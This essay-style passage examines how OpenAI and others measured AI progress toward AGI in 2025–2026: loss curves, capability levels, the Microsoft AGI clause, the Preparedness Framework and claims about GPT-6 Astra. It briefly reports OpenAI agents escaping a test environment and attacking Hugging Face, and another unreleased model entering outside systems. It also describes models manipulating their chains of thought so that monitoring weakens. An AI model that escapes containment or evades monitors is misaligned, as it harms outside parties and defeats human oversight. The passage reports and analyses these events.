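OpenAI measured its models' log perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives Pachocki's main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the models typically gave the correct token a 37% and 40% chance, respectively. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or roughly 50%.

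METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then looked at how fast the loss was falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data from 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range runs from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

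This was a break by the trend-line definition of continuous progress, because extending the 2022–2025 line into 2026 would have given a badly wrong prediction. But the speed of progress changed abruptly, while the loss didn't jump from one level to another. OpenAI released several models as the loss fell, so there were intermediate systems to learn from, as its argument requires. There was less time to learn from them, though. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

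Techkoll reports that neither METR's own capability index nor that of the research group Epoch AI shows a matching break in 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates the break in its index to April 2024, after which the best scores rose almost twice as fast, and notes that reasoning models arrived at roughly that time. OpenAI's loss barely reflected this faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the progress came from later stages of training.

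METR researchers have suggested a hypothesis that could reconcile the two pictures. Models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of thought. Improvement in the second can raise test scores while the loss stays flat. A steady index could therefore hide one source of progress taking over from another, so whether progress counts as continuous depends on the measure.

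There is also a more ordinary explanation for the bend. gw (2026), a LessWrong user, argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply computing power it could not use well before. If that is right, some of the speed comes from catching up and may not last. It would also be a small example of the compute overhang that Altman's 2023 footnote warned about.

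The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI had admitted its test sample is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's measurements alone explain the shape.

OpenAI's argument would have a problem even if progress followed a perfectly smooth curve. Safeguards have to deal with a model's abilities, and developers can forecast that the next model will predict text better without knowing that it will be able to do original mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

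Some dangers also appear before a model is released and outsiders can learn from it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their internal test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The 2025 statement had proposed secure testing for models too risky to release.

### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026) published *An Alien Mind*, an essay on where AI was heading and how unprepared he thought everyone was, on September 6, two months before the loss figures. Parts of it fit the 2025 argument well. Pachocki attributes progress mainly to increasing computing power, and he describes AI surpassing people in one way after another, with no final threshold. He wrote that to become very useful or very dangerous, AI doesn't need to match all human abilities and "just needs to surpass enough of them".

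The progress Pachocki describes is continuous but not reassuring, because a model can be poor at some ordinary tasks and already superhuman at breaking into computers. Its remaining weaknesses therefore don't show that there is still time before it becomes dangerous. He added that the more ways AI surpasses people, the harder it becomes to tell how capable it is. This makes each system harder to learn from.

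The essay's main example of a safety method supports both OpenAI and its critics. When OpenAI trains a reasoning model, it rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the chain of thought. The model then has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and researchers can read the reasoning to check for them. OpenAI saw the potential of this method while developing reasoning models, and in its 2025 statement it expected safety to advance in this way.

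But Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the method is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning down, so the same progress that lowers loss also weakens the monitoring.

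This is much like what Mowshowitz had predicted, except that the safeguard is weakening gradually and OpenAI noticed. He still called the situation alarming in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*.

Pachocki expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude", with AI increasingly driving its own development. He is comparing these jumps with the progress of the previous three years, so they needn't be breaks in a trend. A bigger problem for the 2025 argument is his admission that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize from training to new situations. Without one, a model's good behaviour today is limited evidence of how its successor will behave in different situations. OpenAI said in 2025 that such evidence was not definitive, but it still treated learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe.

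Pachocki also proposes a different remedy from the 2025 statement, which was about how to release models. He wants developers to scale models up only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards, and he called for governments to coordinate internationally.

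Kahn found one of the essay's arguments circular, because Pachocki's strongest reason for quickly training smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. The reasoning isn't circular if attackers will get powerful models whatever OpenAI does. But every developer can make this argument, which gives each a reason not to slow down first. Pachocki himself warned against letting the need for defence become an excuse for recklessness.

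His November post proposed how slowdowns might work. As Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. This is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for in 2025, since it would set stopping points on the continuum in advance. Loss alone would not be enough, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A developer could stay under a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

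## From five levels to an "AGI era": how OpenAI has marked progress

A company that treats AGI as one point on a continuum still has to tell its employees, investors and partners how far along it is. OpenAI tried to do this long before it published its loss curve, and its first well-known attempt did not include AGI.

### Five levels, none of them AGI

In July 2024, OpenAI's managers presented a five-level scale to staff, Bloomberg reported. Level 1 is chatbots, which converse in ordinary language. Level 2 is "reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Level 3 is agents, which can take actions. Level 4 is innovators, which help people invent things, and level 5 is AI that does the work of an entire organization. The managers put OpenAI at level 1 but close to level 2, and according to The Decoder, they showed a model based on GPT-4 that came closer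 to human reasoning.

Google DeepMind had already proposed a different scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which grades AI against skilled adults. A "competent" system matches at least the median, an "expert" one the top tenth, and a "virtuoso" one the top hundredth, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. DeepMind's researchers placed the chatbots of the time in the lowest grade, "emerging", which METR summarizes as roughly matching an unskilled person. They graded generality separately because a system can be superhuman at one task, such as chess, and unable to do anything else.

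DeepMind's levels measure how well a system performs, while OpenAI's describe the kind of work it does. An AI that ran a small company badly might therefore reach OpenAI's top level but only DeepMind's bottom one. An AI that answered almost any question better than 99% of specialists, but couldn't act on its answers, would be a "virtuoso" on DeepMind's scale and only a "reasoner" on OpenAI's. OpenAI's levels also appear sequential, though a model could help with inventions before it becomes a dependable agent.

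Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) compared the five levels to those used for self-driving cars. The levels for cars specify what the driver still has to do, but OpenAI published no such instructions for its own levels, so nobody had to behave differently when a model reached a higher one.

In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024), Fortune's reporter asked whether AGI would arrive at level 5, at level 4 when an AI helped cure cancer, or at some level 6 not yet on the list, and where superintelligence belonged. She suspected that the vagueness was useful because OpenAI could claim to be on the verge of level 2 and show that it was keeping up without frightening anyone. She added that the scale would not prevent the company from suddenly announcing that it had skipped a level or two.

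The Decoder matched the Charter's definition of AGI to level 5, but Altman has never settled on one level. In January 2025 he said that for each of the five levels, you could find people who would call it AGI. Leaving AGI off the list is consistent with seeing it as a range on a continuum. But Goldman's suspicion had stronger support in a contract OpenAI had signed, under which the date of AGI's arrival was worth a great deal of money.

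### The clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover. Declaring AGI would therefore have cut off OpenAI's most important backer from the technology it had been paying to develop.

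A contract like that needs a firmer definition than the Charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the companies agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This threshold has little to do with intelligence. A merely good model with a billion subscribers might reach it, even if a price war might keep a brilliant one from ever doing so.

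The law can consistently draw a line across a continuum. It makes people adults on a particular birthday, even though they mature gradually. But anyone can check a birthday, and teenagers can't become legal adults sooner by declaring that they are. Under the original arrangement, the party that stood to gain from AGI was also the one that would declare it.

The companies changed this in an agreement that OpenAI (2025) published on October 28, 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would still end if the panel confirmed that AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's exclusive rights,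 and its Azure cloud service's exclusivity in selling access to OpenAI's models, would also last only until AGI. That same month, Altman predicted that AGI would go "whooshing by".

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it remained the same. Both lasted until April 27, when OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports its removal as fact.

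The companies had not agreed on what AGI was. The Decoder, citing The Information, traces the new negotiations to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. But the change also meant that an OpenAI executive could say AGI had arrived without raising the question of who owned what, as such a statement would have done until April.

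### Automated research and dangerous capabilities

On the day of the October 2025 agreement, Altman said OpenAI was on course to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman announced on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI had reached the first goal. That was on schedule, though OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

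The second goal has become looser. In its June 2026 plan, OpenAI wrote that by March 2028 it "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". It didn't say how it would measure the fraction. If AI ran nine out of ten experiments but people chose all of them, AI's share of the research would be 90% counting only the experiments run, but could be much lower if choosing them also counted. The plan also promises everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", which makes AGI sound like a product.

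The most precise markers are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for models that could cause severe harm. The second version, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, each with a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches either threshold until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explains that High capability in cybersecurity, for example, requires tighter security and, before outside release, protections against misuse. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities.

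In the self-improvement category, OpenAI rates a model High if, compared with a 2024 baseline, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It rates a model Critical, the highest level of danger, if the model can fully automate AI research. The automated researcher that Altman promised by 2028 comes very close to that description.

OpenAI's leaders deny that AGI is a threshold, but the company uses thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities. These positions are compatible because OpenAI has to decide whether to release a model, and that decision needs a cut-off even if a skill such as breaking into computers improves gradually.

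Models have moved quickly between these cut-offs. OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biological risk in July 2025. In cybersecurity, GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise that August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though every new model might reach High. Eight months later, in August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released.

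Critical means, roughly, that a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed Astra for more safety testing and limited access to its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and started on another version of the framework after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. The framework was evidently incomplete, but crossing this threshold changed what OpenAI did, which can't be shown for any of the five levels.

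### What Altman and Brockman said in 2026

Early in the year, Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as a "spiritual" statement, not a literal one, and that AGI would still take many "medium-sized breakthroughs". The Verge quoted both remarks under the headline *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

On a podcast released on July 25, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, setting off progress that may be hard to control. The podcast came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Altman expected the singularity to be "hugely positive".

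In an interview for Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), published by TIME in August, Altman said he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. On an episode of the Sources podcast released on September 1, he called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

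OpenAI released Astra two days later. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as leaving the decision to the reader but adding, "I think we’re there." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

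Some of these statements are easy to reconcile. Altman can think AGI is a bad term and still say when he would use it. He did much the same in 2025. Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that Altman began the year confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI and by August was calling the term not useful. Brockman can also personally believe something that his company hasn't formally adopted.

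In December 2025, Altman proposed agreeing that AGI had already gone by, but eight months later he expected it by the end of the year. Both can be true only if he was using two definitions. He and Brockman also seem to disagree about Astra. Brockman thought it might be AGI, but Altman was probably thinking of a later system, since OpenAI had announced Astra's delay before TIME published his forecast. On a continuum, a disagreement of a few months is small, but it shows that OpenAI's leaders don't apply an agreed test for AGI.

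Altman's July remark doesn't fit the usual account, in which the singularity follows AGI because AI has to become about as good as people at research before it can take over its own improvement. A month before he forecast AGI, he spoke of already being in the singularity. That makes sense if he meant only that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which is close to what he had written in *The Gentle Singularity*. In the stronger sense that ABC News describes, the remark conflicts with OpenAI's plan, since the company expected AI to do a significant fraction of its research only in 2028.

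Calling the term "AGI" "irrelevant" also fits poorly with OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If the word means nothing, it's hard to see how anyone could hold the company to that mission.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that by December 2, Altman was promising that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. Such a model would meet his 2023 definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", and perhaps a definition of superintelligence too. The promise fits his August forecast better than it fits Brockman's view that AGI had already arrived.

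### Is Astra AGI?

Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, as Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. It also helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. It fell well short of a perfect score on a test of the ordinary computer work that millions of office employees do every day. Astra scored 72.6% on that test and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

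Astra's 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI adapts to unfamiliar problems, looks more like evidence of generality. But Franzen notes that OpenAI ran the test with its own supporting software, while other models may have used different setups. That software can greatly affect the score. In August, Nvidia had reported 100% on the public part of the test with an elaborate system built around AI models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

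Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition. The Charter requires AGI to outperform people at most paid work, and neither the computer-work score nor the employment figures show that Astra does. Astra meets the looser standard of being "generally smarter than humans" in mathematics, but it is debatable whether that is enough to count as "generally". On the five levels, it has some of the abilities of an agent and some of an innovator, but nobody has shown it doing the work of an organization.

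Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google would say that AGI came years ago. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general, even though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them for. By this definition, those models were already AGI, and Astra is a much more capable one.

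Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, takes nearly the opposite view. He would require a system to match all human cognitive abilities, and offered to eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. This standard fits the word "general" in AGI, but it also means that failing at one thing a child can do could postpone AGI indefinitely, even if AI were already doing most scientific research. Pachocki's warning that AI "just needs to surpass enough" human abilities to be dangerous applies well before AI meets Walsh's standard.

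Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness judges a system by how it learns. He thinks a truly intelligent one would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Astra fails that test, though a company deciding whether to buy it has little reason to care how much it read. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field, thinks Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Astra's contribution on prime gaps is evidence against at least the first claim.

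Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, would accept no test score as proof of AGI until there is a stable definition to test against. She finds a flaw in each of OpenAI's definitions. The Charter's depends on what labour markets and institutions reward, and "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. Her objection applies equally to anyone who is confident that Astra is not AGI.

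The technology writer M.G. Siegler thinks Brockman was using AGI as the marketing term it had become. He found the declaration flippant because it suggested that the world was about to change overnight when it wasn't. He was more interested in another detail of the launch, that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. If that continued and accelerated, he wrote, it would arguably matter far more than any declaration of AGI. Siegler also doubts there will ever be a single moment when everything changes, which puts him closer to OpenAI's stated position than Brockman was that day.

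Brockman has a reasonable defence. He conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said only that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Historians disagree by decades about when the Industrial Revolution began, but they still know roughly what the term means. If AGI is a stretch of a continuum, "era" is a better word for it than "arrival". But historians named the Industrial Revolution after seeing its effects, while Brockman named his era at a product launch, with Astra's effects on work and science still to come.
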